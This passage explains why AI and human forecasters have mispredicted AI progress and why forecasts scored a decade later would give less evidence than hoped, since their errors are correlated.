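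Both AI and human forecasters have been weak at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI solved one before the year ended. One possible reason for the error is that good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when the rate keeps rising. The superforecasters' spending forecasts in the XPT failed in this way.

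The misses may also be weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem because, like the XPT's four misses on AI, they may share a single cause. A forecaster who now raises every estimate to compensate could overshoot. Instructing a system to adopt a fast-progress view doesn't help either. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say it then gives higher numbers for everything related to AI without working out what the view implies.

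Conditional questions, such as how a chip shortage would affect AI progress, would be the most useful for planning. When the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and the institute is now preparing a better test. It is also using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which they cannot do with the AI industry.

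Even waiting ten years to score forecasts would provide less evidence than one might hope. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts about AI in 2036. Most of the answers would depend on how fast AI had progressed overall. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 forecasts would count as about 3.3 independent ones, while the first ten alone would count as about 2.7. Organisers would learn more from a smaller set of questions with less in common, such as the price of memory chips, the number of robots in warehouses and the share of court filings that AI drafts.
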